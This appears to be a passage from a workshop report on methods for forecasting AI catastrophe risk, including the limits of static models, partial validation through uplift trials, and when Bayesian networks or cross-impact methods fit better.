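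Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well in the past. Models of AI catastrophe have no such record, so any weights would themselves be expert judgements.

Workshop participants also worried that most risk models are static. These models describe a typical attack on a fixed defense, although attackers and defenders both adapt. Repeating the variables at successive time steps would help but would add many uncertain inputs. Analysts could instead update a simple model whenever a much more capable AI appears or an important assumption fails, but participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep doing so.

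The hardest problem is the lack of outcomes to compare with the forecasts, since the models are meant to help prevent the catastrophes they forecast. Participants suggested testing parts of a risk model instead. For example, researchers could give novice hackers access to an AI model and compare their improvement with the experts' estimate. No similar trial could show how racing affects the chance of a federal law.

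### Where cross-impact methods keep an advantage

A Bayesian network is the better choice for estimating the chance that a capability jump and a serious alignment failure both happen by the end of 2031. It needs no more answers than Gordon's matrix, and the answers can't contradict one another. Cross-impact methods are more useful when many factors affect one another and nobody can say which comes first. Experts in AI policy and AI safety can each judge the links they know without first agreeing on a single diagram. Cross-impact balances also test whether a combination such as intense racing and weak policy would sustain itself, which the other methods don't do directly.

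A group could first score all 12 links, then build a network over time from the strong ones. If each factor had only one strong influence besides its own past, the yearly tables would shrink from 64 entries to 16.
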